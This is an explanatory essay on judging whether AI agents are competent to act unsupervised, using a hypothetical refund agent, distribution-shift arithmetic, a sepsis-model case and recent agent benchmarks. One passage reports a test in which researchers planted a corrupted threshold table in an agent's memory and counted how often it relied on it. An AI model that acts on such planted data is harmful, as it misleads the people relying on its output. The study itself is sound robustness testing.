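# When an AI system is competent to act without supervision: how the answer depends on context and how to measure it

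## What it means for an AI system to be competent to act alone

AI systems now pay refunds, change records, edit software and drive vehicles, as well as produce text. Whoever deploys such a system has to decide which tasks it may do without anyone checking. An action is unsupervised if it takes effect before a person has looked at it. A system is competent at a task if it can meet a stated standard on that task under stated conditions.

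To judge whether an AI system is competent to act alone, we have to specify the system, the task, the context in which it will work, and the standard it has to meet. If any of these is missing, two people can correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same test results.

### The system: model, harness and configuration

Many of these systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, defines a model as something that takes text in, puts text out and stops. It has no memory between calls and cannot carry out actions itself. It can write a request to use a tool, such as a search of the order database, but other software has to run the search.

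The harness is the software around the model. It calls the model, runs the model's tool calls, returns the results to the model and ends the loop when the work is finished. An agent is the model and the harness together. Some developers use "scaffolding" for the model's instructions and tool descriptions, while others use "harness" for everything around the model. Hugging Face acknowledges that usage has not settled. The broader sense of "harness" is simpler and is adequate for judging competence.

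The same model can behave very differently with different instructions, tools or memory. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the developer of the Claude models, treats any test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model working together. Each test therefore covers a configuration, meaning one model in one harness with its settings, tools and permissions, which the model's name alone does not identify. A shop that tests an agent on one order database and then connects it to another has a new configuration, even though the model is the same.

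### A refund agent

A hypothetical online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. An AI agent reads each request, looks up the order, payment and delivery records, applies the shop's refund policy, and pays or refuses the refund. In routine requests, the records agree and the policy is clear. In others, the records conflict. For example, the courier's log may show a delivery while the warehouse lists the parcel as returned. A few requests are disputes between the customer and the shop over what happened, such as whether a lamp broke before or after it arrived. A decision counts as correct if the shop's senior staff would have made the same one after seeing the whole file.

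All the figures are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Kind of request | Requests a month | Success rate | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 99% | 8,910 | 90 |
| Conflicting records | 800 | 90% | 720 | 80 |
| Disputed | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 97.5% | 9,750 | 250 |

The 97.5% average is correct, but it doesn't match the agent's accuracy on any of the three kinds of request. Disputes make up 2% of the requests but 32% of the errors. Suppose the shop wants at least 95% of decisions to be correct. The same agent passes if that means 95% overall, but passes only on routine requests if it means 95% for each kind.

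### Stating the task, the context and the standard

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), engineers who work on autonomous vehicles, offer a careful set of definitions in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. Their running example is a delivery truck that must carry doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it.

In this usage, the agent consists of the algorithms, models and data that choose the truck's route, including any approximations the designers had to make. The truck and other hardware belong to the context, along with the road network, roadside sensors, weather, traffic and onboard computing power. Outcomes are what the agent's actions bring about, such as the delivery time, the number of interceptions, the number of damaged doughnuts and the courtesy shown to other road users. An evaluator judges those outcomes. This could be the dispatcher,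 the bakery's owner, a city official, a monitoring program or the agent itself. The competence standard is the benchmark, or set of benchmarks, against which the evaluator compares the outcomes.

In their notation a measure of competence is I(· | C, A, Σ), where the vertical bar means "given". The measure has a value only given a context C, an agent A and a standard Σ, all of them relative to a delegated task. (The paper goes on to describe five such measures that an agent might compute about itself, which bear on whether a system can recognise its own limits.)

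These definitions also apply to a language-model agent, with one adjustment. A refund agent's tools and data are outside the model, so they are part of the context, as the truck's sensors are. But a tester can fix them in advance and write them down. A configuration is in effect the model plus the part of the context that its operators control. The customers, their requests and the state of the records can still vary.

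Different evaluators can apply different standards to the same run. A dispatcher might accept a fast delivery that drew three complaints from other drivers, while a city official might not. In a real case from Anthropic, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It failed the test as written but got the customer a better result than the expected solution would have. A traveller and an airline could reasonably disagree about whether that was competent work.

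When an agent produces fluent text, its outcomes also need to be judged separately from that text. An agent can end a session with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether the money moved, and a polite message to the customer is no evidence that it did.

Israelsen and colleagues contrast two descriptions of the same truck. In the broad one, the agent lets the truck navigate city streets safely and carry heavy loads in hot, humid weather. The other specifies the conditions. In this configuration and on this road network, the truck can avoid the gang over a range of 80 km, with a payload of 200 kg, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors operate at between 0 and 30 °C.

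They describe the broad kind as "marginalizing" over some of the variables, a term from statistics for averaging across conditions instead of stating them. The refund agent's overall score is a statement of this type, since it weights each success rate by that kind's share of the requests:

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.975

A broad statement can be true under some mix of conditions, but the reader cannot tell which mix. The statement bound to specific conditions can be tested, and anyone can see its limits. It does not cover a load of 300 kg, for example. The truck might still succeed with that load, but nobody has yet claimed that it would.

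A bound statement can give the task, context and standard in one line. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) includes a sample requirement for a neural network that estimates distances for a simulated self-driving car: "when sunny, 99% of obstacles must be detected in time to avoid them". This sets no requirement for driving at night. The equivalent for the refund agent would be that, with this model, harness and set of tools, it correctly decides 99% of requests where the records agree and the policy is clear.

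Deciding how much context to include in a statement of competence takes judgement, because most differences in context are harmless. Israelsen and colleagues observe that an agent that can deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread or medical supplies over the same roads. But a late instruction to save fuel, or to obey the speed limit at all times, could matter a great deal if the designers never planned for it. The definitions include context but don't specify which parts of it will matter.

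### Why one good performance is weak evidence

People don't demand this sort of statement about a human colleague. If a clerk handles a messy dispute well, the manager assumes the clerk can also handle a routine refund, and is nearly always right.

Israelsen and colleagues open their paper with a point from a 2023 interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Brooks said that when we watch a person do something, we quickly know what else that person can do, but that the way we reason "from a performance to a competence" does not work for AI.

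*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) describes a program that could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also point to the baby, and would see at once that a collage of baby parts is not a baby. The program had only a rough statistical estimate of where the baby was in the picture, and could have labeled the collage a baby too. The example uses the technology of 2014, but the mistake of crediting a machine with the other skills a person would have does not depend on that technology.

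The inference works for people because we know which human skills tend to occur together. Machine skills also occur together, but in different combinations. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a difference in the "shape" of capabilities. A model may have the same average score as a person but be inconsistent across questions on which a person would be consistent.

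Experiments support Brooks's main point but qualify another. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, by now a very old model. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem did not correlate with how hard people found it. Other participants, asked to predict the results, wrongly expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for humans, though the decline they predicted was about half as steep as the one they predicted for a person.

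The evidence on such estimates is more mixed than Brooks suggests in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, where he says they are usually far too high. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some mistakes by a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly good. All the mistaken answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. Of the parents who saw the bizarre ones, 39% wanted a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49% of the other parents. Strange errors can therefore put people off a system that would have served them well. Using a system repeatedly doesn't reliably correct overestimates or underestimates. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they are not, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI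 Collaboration* (2026) argues that both kinds of error persist through repeated use.

These misjudgements matter because people use them to decide what to delegate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) show in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a more able system can do worse in use for this reason alone. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. A user who sees the second do multivariable calculus gives it all three kinds of problem, and if these come up equally often, a third of the answers are wrong.

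To test whether this happens outside a thought experiment, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in which a person saw how a language model had answered one question and then revised a forecast about another. People did not change their forecasts for most randomly paired questions, which suggests that they generalize only between questions that seem related. The researchers then trained a small model to imitate these judgements and used it to simulate a user choosing what to delegate. GPT-4 scored best of eight models when the simulated user required only 50% confidence and worst when the user required 99%, though in the second case the scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the leader. A gap that small, between models since superseded, is weak evidence that stronger models generally mislead people more, but the calculus example does not depend on that claim.

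Brooks also makes the much more contested claim that language models cannot reason at all, but the argument about inference does not depend on it. The manager of the refund agent can misjudge the agent without having any view on whether it can reason. She sees it settle a hundred routine requests with one error, trusts it as she would a clerk with the same record, and lets it handle disputes, where it is wrong two times in five.

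### Ability, freedom and authority

What a system can do is easy to confuse with how much freedom it has, and both with what it has permission to do.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice they make regardless of the agent's ability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, and a weak one may run alone all day on a simple, well-bounded job. Developers also choose the agent's range of tools. An agent that works through sums unwatched with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but can affect very little, while one that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has less autonomy and can affect much more.

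Authority is separate from competence because it comes from whoever is responsible for the task. One of Anthropic's sample tests requires a refund agent to verify the customer's identity and pay out no more than 100. If a customer is owed 400, the agent may judge this correctly and the payment tool may allow the payment, but the agent still has no authority to send it. A shop can also authorise its agent to settle disputes that it judges correctly 60% of the time. The agent would then have the authority to settle them, although granting it would be a bad decision.

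So a high test score is a reason to grant permission, but it is not permission itself, and a payment is not authorised just because a tool accepts it. Supervision also comes in degrees, which complicates both the choice of how much to use and the evidence of what the system can do alone. According to Brooks, most successful AI deployments have a person somewhere in the loop whose intelligence "smooths the edges". Someone using a search engine, for example, picks the good result and ignores the rest. He says remote staff helped the driverless cars in San Francisco out of trouble every couple of minutes. The record of such a deployment reflects the combined performance of the system and the person. If a clerk at the shop reads every refund decision before it takes effect and corrects all 250 wrong ones, the customers see no errors, and the shop cannot tell from the complaints file how the agent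 would do on its own.

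## Why success in one setting does not guarantee success in another

A manager who lets a refund agent handle disputes gives it a harder task, which can lower its success rate. The rate can also fall when neither the task nor the agent has changed, because it is an average over the cases that happened to come up, and a new setting brings different cases.

### Error as an average over cases

Let x be a case as the system receives it, and y the right answer to it. For the refund agent, x is the request together with the order, payment and delivery records, and y is either "refund" or "refuse". The system's decision is f(x). The setting is P(x, y), the probability that a case x with right answer y comes up. The expected error is then:

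R = Σ P(x, y) · 1[f(x) ≠ y]

The last term is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and the sum runs over all possible cases. The system affects the error only through f, and the setting affects it only through P, so the error can rise when P changes even if f stays the same. Distribution shift is a difference in P between the cases in a system's training or tests and the cases it meets in use.

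P(x, y) is the product of P(x), which is how often each input comes up, and P(y | x), which is how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. Either part can change between settings.

The easiest change to calculate is in the mix of cases. If kind k makes up a share w_k of the cases and has an error rate e_k, the formula becomes R = Σ w_k e_k. Suppose a bad Christmas for the couriers moves the shop's mix from 90% routine, 8% conflicting and 2% disputed to 70%, 20% and 10%, while the agent stays exactly as good at each kind:

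0.70 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.067

The success rate falls from 97.5% to 93.3%, and wrong decisions rise from 250 a month to 670. Disputes add 320 errors and conflicting records add 120, while routine requests produce 20 fewer. The agent met a 95% overall standard in November but now fails it. The shop could have predicted this only because it had measured each kind of request separately.

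Inputs can also change within a kind, so that e_k moves while w_k stays the same. Suppose the shop hires a second courier, which takes half of the routine parcels and marks returns with a code that the agent often misreads. The agent still gets 99% of routine requests right with the old courier's logs, but only 91% with the new ones:

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.05

Routine requests now produce 450 errors a month instead of 90. Reweighting the old test results could not have revealed this, because none of the tested requests came with the new logs. Statisticians call any change in P(x) that does not change the correct answer to any input "covariate shift", which includes both the Christmas mix and the new courier.

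Under "concept shift", the right answer itself changes. Suppose the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, and 5% of routine requests arrive between those two limits. They used to deserve a refund and now they don't. If an agent with error rate e keeps applying the old rule, and the right answer has flipped for a share s of its yes-or-no decisions, its new error rate is:

(1 − s)e + s(1 − e) = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.059

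This assumes that the agent was as accurate on those requests as on other routine ones. An agent that followed the old rule more accurately would now get more of those requests wrong.

| Change from the original setting | Overall success rate | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 250 |
| More conflicts and disputes | 93.3% | 670 |
| New courier's logs | 93.9% | 610 |
| Shorter return window | 93.1% | 691 |

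The totals are so close that the shop can't tell from them what went wrong, and the possible causes need very different remedies. More disputes require more staff, and the new logs require new tests. The shorter window does damage when the shop changes the rule without telling the agent, so the remedy may only be to update the policy text in the agent's instructions. A language model that reads the new rule there may well apply it correctly.

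### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Hospitals faced several of these changes at once when they used an alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, built a model that scores each patient's risk from the record and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

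Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the model's first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

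Part of the variation in how useful the alerts are is pure change of mix. At Michigan the model caught 33% of patients with sepsis and correctly stayed silent for 83% of the others. If π is the share of patients with sepsis, the share of alerts that are right is:

0.33π / (0.33π + 0.17(1 − π))

This gives about 12% at Michigan. With the same two rates, the model would be right in about 4% of its alerts in a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, and in about 33% of its alerts in a ward where 20% have it.

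The share of patients with sepsis can't explain the low AUC, though, because the AUC always compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, so something else must also have differed. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting and treating sepsis, lists differences between hospitals in patients, practices and data quality, and notes that how sepsis is defined also strongly affects the results. A change in definition is a concept shift, because the same patient record can count as sepsis under one definition and not under another.

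Epic then replaced the model. Version 1 used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, while version 2, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, researchers followed version 2 through 227,091 inpatient stays at four large US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Local training can't explain the whole increase from Michigan's 0.63, because the patients and the definition of sepsis also changed. Results still varied widely between institutions and most alerts were still false, so the researchers advised each hospital to test the model on its own patients before relying on it.

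### Why a test score can hide the problem

Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on cases they hold back at random from the same collection as the training data. Such a test estimates R for the original P but provides little evidence about R in any other setting. Two papers from 2020 explain why R can differ greatly between settings.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures with the same arrangement correctly but failed when the shapes swapped corners. It had learned the positions and ignored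 the shapes, which the original test could not reveal because its pictures had the same arrangement as the training pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on the held-back cases. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. The copies scored almost identically on the ordinary test, but their scores varied much more on some kinds of altered images, such as pixelated ones.

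The refund example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second agent gets 98% of routine requests right, 95% of those with conflicting records and 85% of disputes. Under the original mix it scores 97.5%, the same as the first agent, so a shop comparing those averages would have no basis for choosing between them. Under the Christmas mix it scores 96.1%, against 93.3% for the first agent, and makes 280 fewer wrong decisions a month.

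Later work showed that ordinary test scores are more informative than these examples suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image models across a range of shifts and found that models with higher scores on the original test usually had higher scores on the shifted one too, and the relation was often nearly linear. It was much weaker for some shifts, including one between hospitals in a collection of tissue images. A model can also keep its rank while its success rate drops well below the standard, and the rate matters more than the rank when deciding whether to let a system act alone.

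### What trips up current agents

A language-model agent has learned from a far wider range of material than the networks in those papers, which each learned one task from one dataset. Much of the difference between the agent's settings is in the files, tools and instructions around it.

In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) measured how often work that succeeds in one setting fails in another, using agents that build test problems for software tools. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated computing environment with its own files. For each test problem, it had to set up a real software project, write scripts to run it, and show, for example, that a certain test failed before a bug fix and passed afterwards. After each stage, BenchMeUp copied the agent's files into a fresh container and reran everything.

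For 108 of the 198 finished problems, at least one stage that had worked in the agent's own container failed in a fresh one. There were 170 such failures, and in 82 of them the build depended on something left over in the original container, such as a package the agent had installed but never added to its setup script. The agent's evidence that the stage worked was accurate, but only for its own container, which no user of the problem would have.

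The 198 leave out 134 candidates that the agents dropped, so 55% isn't the failure rate for everything they attempted. The agents ran on deepseek-v4-flash, which the researchers chose for its low cost, and a stronger model might do better. Existing repair and testing tools could not use seven of the 196 finished problems that passed the final packaging check, in some cases because outside software had changed since the agents built them.

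Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, tested an agent that had to find faults in synthetic recordings of the noise inside an electric car. They varied, one at a time, whether the agent had ready-made programs for measuring a recording and detecting each of nine fault types, instructions for using those programs, and a file with the thresholds at which a measurement counts as a fault. They ran each combination of setup and question ten times.

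On the hardest question the agent had to name every fault in 50 recordings and say when it occurred. The score is an F1 score, which is 1 only if the agent finds every fault and invents none. The stronger model, GPT 5.6 terra, and the weaker GPT 5.6 luna got these average scores:

| What the agent had | GPT 5.6 terra | GPT 5.6 luna |
|---|---|---|
| No programs | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Programs only | 0.60 | 0.26 |
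| Programs and instructions | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Programs, instructions and thresholds | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The fully equipped agent was almost perfect with the model terra, but when luna replaced terra, its scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.32). The swap made almost no difference when the question was only whether each recording was faulty. The average of the accuracies on faulty and clean recordings was 0.95 with terra and 0.94 with luna. Someone who tested luna only on this easier question would have concluded that the swap was safe.

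The mix of cases can also greatly affect how often an agent is right. When Terra had programs and instructions but no thresholds, it called a faulty recording faulty in all ten runs, but called a clean one clean in only two of ten. If those rates held for recordings in general, the agent would be right 92% of the time in a laboratory where 90% of recordings are faulty, and 28% of the time where 10% are. Ten runs on one recording of each kind are far too few to establish such rates, but an agent that nearly always gives the same answer will score well wherever that answer is usually correct.

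The researchers also planted a second, corrupted table of thresholds in the agent's memory. When the instructions mentioned both sources equally, the agent relied on the correct table alone in 25 of 30 runs, on the corrupted one alone in 4, and on both in 1. When the instructions named the correct source first, it used the correct table every time. When the model reasoned for longer, it consulted both tables more often, in 11 of 30 runs, but its scores did not improve. A small edit to the instructions could therefore keep corrupted data out of the answer.

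Both studies deal with narrow technical work and substantial changes of setting. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines much smaller changes, using a Google DeepMind test of 544 simple prompts in groups of four related ones. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models answer in one turn without tools, so a harness can't cause their errors.

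The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and succeeded at least once in every group of variants. On average, they succeeded consistently in 85.8% of the groups. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

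Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in one of four attempts, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. Some of the fall to 85.8% also comes from counting a group as correct only when every answer in it is right. If each of four independent answers has a 97% chance of being right, all four will be right only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. Models may therefore fail somewhere in a group even if they are no worse at one variant than at another.

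### How errors add up over many steps

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single task. If each of a task's n steps succeeds with probability p, failures are independent, and one failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step task succeeds 90.4% of the time and a 100-step task succeeds 36.6% of the time.

Suppose a shop's routine refund takes six steps: reading the request, finding the order, checking the payment, checking the delivery, applying the policy and issuing the decision. If the system handles 99% of whole requests correctly, each step succeeds 99.83% of the time, or fails about once in 600. If a new setting lowers each step to 99%, the success rate for whole requests falls to 94.1% and no longer meets a 95% standard. A test of any one step on 100 cases would usually show no more than one error in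 either setting, so the shop would probably miss the change unless it tested whole requests.

The formula underestimates success when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If the agent repairs a share r of failed steps, the success rate for each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p at 99% and r at 90%, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and a task of 100 steps succeeds 90.5% of the time instead of 36.6%. BenchMeUp depended on this kind of repair. It sent each failed check back to the agent, which revised its files and tried again. If every failed check had been final, only 90 of the 198 finished problems would have remained.

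Those repairs worked because a check outside the agent's container reported each failure, and because a failed build does no harm. A refund agent that pays the wrong customer may get no error message and may be unable to recover the money. An agent can also notice a failure and stop before fixing it. In a second experiment by Hildenbrand and colleagues, the agent designed sound-blocking structures and could evaluate up to 60 designs in each run. In one run, it correctly reported that its final design missed the target by half a decibel, but it stopped with 53 evaluations unused.

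Failures are often not independent, so pⁿ can be too high or too low. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with no errors at any step, and the other half have a 98% success rate per step. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 56.6% of 100-step tasks succeed, rather than the 36.6% that pⁿ predicts, because the errors are concentrated in the hard half. An early mistake can also cause later ones. One run of the fault-finding agent lost its recorded results and then reported all 50 recordings as faulty, although half of them were clean. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, it can carry out every later step correctly and still reach the wrong decision.

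### Would larger and more varied training remove the problem?

One could argue that this weakness is temporary. A system trained on enough couriers, hospitals and file formats will rarely meet an input unlike anything it has seen, so its performance should vary less between settings as training grows.

There is good evidence that broader training reduces the accuracy a model loses when its inputs change. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on a standard test and accuracy on shifted versions of it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang et al., 2022) traced the gain mainly to the diversity of the pictures and found that their number contributed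 little. In Humanity's First Exam, the gap was also smallest for some of the strongest models.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that the reliability of agents improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while their accuracy rose steadily.

Even after better training, the mix of cases still affects the overall error rate as long as some kinds of case are harder than others. Suppose a new model halves the refund agent's error rate on every kind of request. The agent would then make 125 errors a month on the original mix and 335 on the Christmas mix, which is still 2.7 times as many. It would comfortably meet a 98% overall standard in November but fail it at Christmas.

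When the right answer depends on something the system never receives, training cannot help. Suppose one shop refunds a 20-day-old purchase and another refuses it, and nothing in the request or the agent's instructions identifies the shop. Any decision the agent makes will be wrong for one of the shops. The people who deploy the agent have to supply the missing information. In the acoustics study, that information was the file of thresholds. On the hardest question, the weaker model with the file did at least as well as the stronger model without it (0.80 versus 0.69), though the difference is within the noise of ten runs.

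## How statistical systems and people use context differently

A clerk who moved from one of those shops to the other would first ask a colleague or read the notice at the till to find out which return policy applied. An agent has only the information that its operators and tools provide. Language models have made it hard to defend some critics' stronger claim that machines cannot use context at all and that people should therefore keep every task that depends on it. Research on human judgement also shows that people use context less well than these critics assume.

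### Why critics doubted that machines could use context

The argument began as a technical problem in logic. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to describe actions formally so that a program could reason about their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates their difficulty with a red object in a house. The program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because no rule specifies that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

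For every action, a programmer can add a statement for each property that the action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N statements, so 20 actions and 100 properties would need nearly 2,000. This is the original frame problem. Logicians have more or less solved it with formal systems that treat a property as unchanged unless there is evidence that it changed.

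Philosophers borrowed the name for the broader question of how anyone works out which facts matter to a task. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and has to update its stored facts. The cup has moved, along with any spoon in it, but the teapot is still where it was. A robot with few facts can check them all, but one that knows as much as a person would have to check only the relevant ones, and which ones are relevant depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is clear.

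The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules could never determine which facts are relevant to a robot. The robot needs to recognise its situation to know which facts are relevant, but it can recognise the situation only from relevant features, and those depend on a wider situation that it must also recognise. He called this "a regress of contexts". The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that anything a robot knows might turn out to be relevant to its task, so nobody can list the relevant facts in advance.

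One reply is that people don't solve the problem perfectly either. A novice chess player often misses the consequences of a move, even with every piece in view. A robot might therefore need only a rule of thumb that stops its search at a sensible point. Fodor objected that this leaves out the hard part, which is deciding where that point is.

These arguments targeted programs that store facts as sentences and reason over them. Some philosophers think neural networks face the frame problem too, but the term now covers many issues. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, already considered many of the philosophical objections only superficially related to the original problem.

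Peter Denning and John Arquilla (2022) use the term "frame problem" even more loosely in *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM. They mean that AI systems tend to make mistakes in contexts other than those they were built or trained for, and they write that nobody has found a good solution. These mistakes are the effect of distribution shift, and a better logic for describing actions would not prevent them.

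Denning and Arquilla argue that a machine has only the data its designers encoded. Training fixes a neural network's internal rules, and retraining is too slow to help when the situation changes during use. The network can't detect that its surroundings have changed, so it can't warn its operator. They also point to what philosophers call a "background of obviousness", the things people know so well that nobody states them. They conclude that humans are "context sensitive" and machines "context free", and recommend that designers assign tasks accordingly.

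### How a language model uses the text it receives

Denning and Arquilla are right that a language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it. The model's behaviour can still vary, because the same parameters produce a different calculation for each text.

Most language models do this through attention, which Vaswani and colleagues (2017) made the basis of a whole network in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more, known as a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the model compares that token's query q with the key k_i of each token i that it can see, and gives token i this weight:

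a_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of each key, and the weights add up to 1. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, giving Σ a_i v_i.

Suppose the refund agent is processing the word "lamp" in a complaint and weighs only two other words, "broken" and "Tuesday". If their scores (the expression inside exp) are 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. In a complaint about late delivery, the scores might be reversed, even though the model's parameters are the same. A real model makes many such comparisons in parallel over many layers, and a single weight rarely has such a clear meaning.

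A language model learns to score the relevance of words without hand-written rules, as training adjusts its parameters until it predicts text well. Dreyfus's regress is a problem for a system that must identify its context by rule before it can select any facts, and attention does not work that way. However, the highest scores may go to the wrong facts, and attention can weigh only what is in the input.

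A model can also pick up a task from its prompt, the text that a user supplies. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that the language model GPT-3 could often perform a task after being given a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. It could also use an invented word correctly in a sentence when given the word's definition.

How much such a model learns from the examples is less clear. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and performance barely dropped. The models seemed to take the format and subject matter from the examples and rely on earlier training for the rest. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the answers, so that a favourable film review was labelled "negative". Small models largely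 ignored the reversal, but the largest ones could follow it.

The shop could try this with the new courier by adding a few explained log entries to the agent's instructions. The courier handles half of the 9,000 monthly routine requests, and the agent gets 91% of those right, compared with 99% of the rest. If the entries raised the 91% to 99%, errors across all routine requests would fall from 450 a month to 90, without retraining.

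The harness can supply more context while the agent works. With retrieval, it searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the input. With memory, it saves notes to a file and adds them to later inputs, so the agent can apply a correction a clerk made last week. Without a saved correction, the agent will repeat the mistake in its next session.

So trained networks can adapt during use, and a system that reads a new return policy and applies it is not "context free". Background knowledge that supposedly goes unstated is also less of an obstacle than it was, because people have written much of it down. Current models normally answer correctly when asked whether a spoon moves with the cup that holds it. Denning and Arquilla's forecast that neural networks are unlikely to reach the level of human experts looks doubtful too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores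 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

Their point about unstated facts still holds for local facts. Suppose everyone in the shop's warehouse knows that one scanner records returns a day late, but nobody has written this down. The agent sees that the courier's log and the warehouse log disagree, but it can't learn why from the logs. It also misses cues that never become input, such as the smell of smoke on a returned jacket. Their advice to test a system thoroughly in each new context also still holds.

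### When context is missing, irrelevant or contradictory

A model's performance can depend on how it receives information, even when it receives everything it needs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models on tasks such as writing a short program, with the instructions given either all at once or over several turns. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread over several turns. When the models received the same pieces in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions to split them up was not the main cause of the drop. The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full answer too early and then stick to it. A refund agent could make the same mistake when a customer mentions only in the third message that the parcel went to an old address.

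A model can answer more questions wrongly when given text that is on the right subject but lacks the answer than when given no text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) reports that Gemma, an open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no supporting text and 66.1% wrongly with text that did not contain enough information. The added text led Gemma to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

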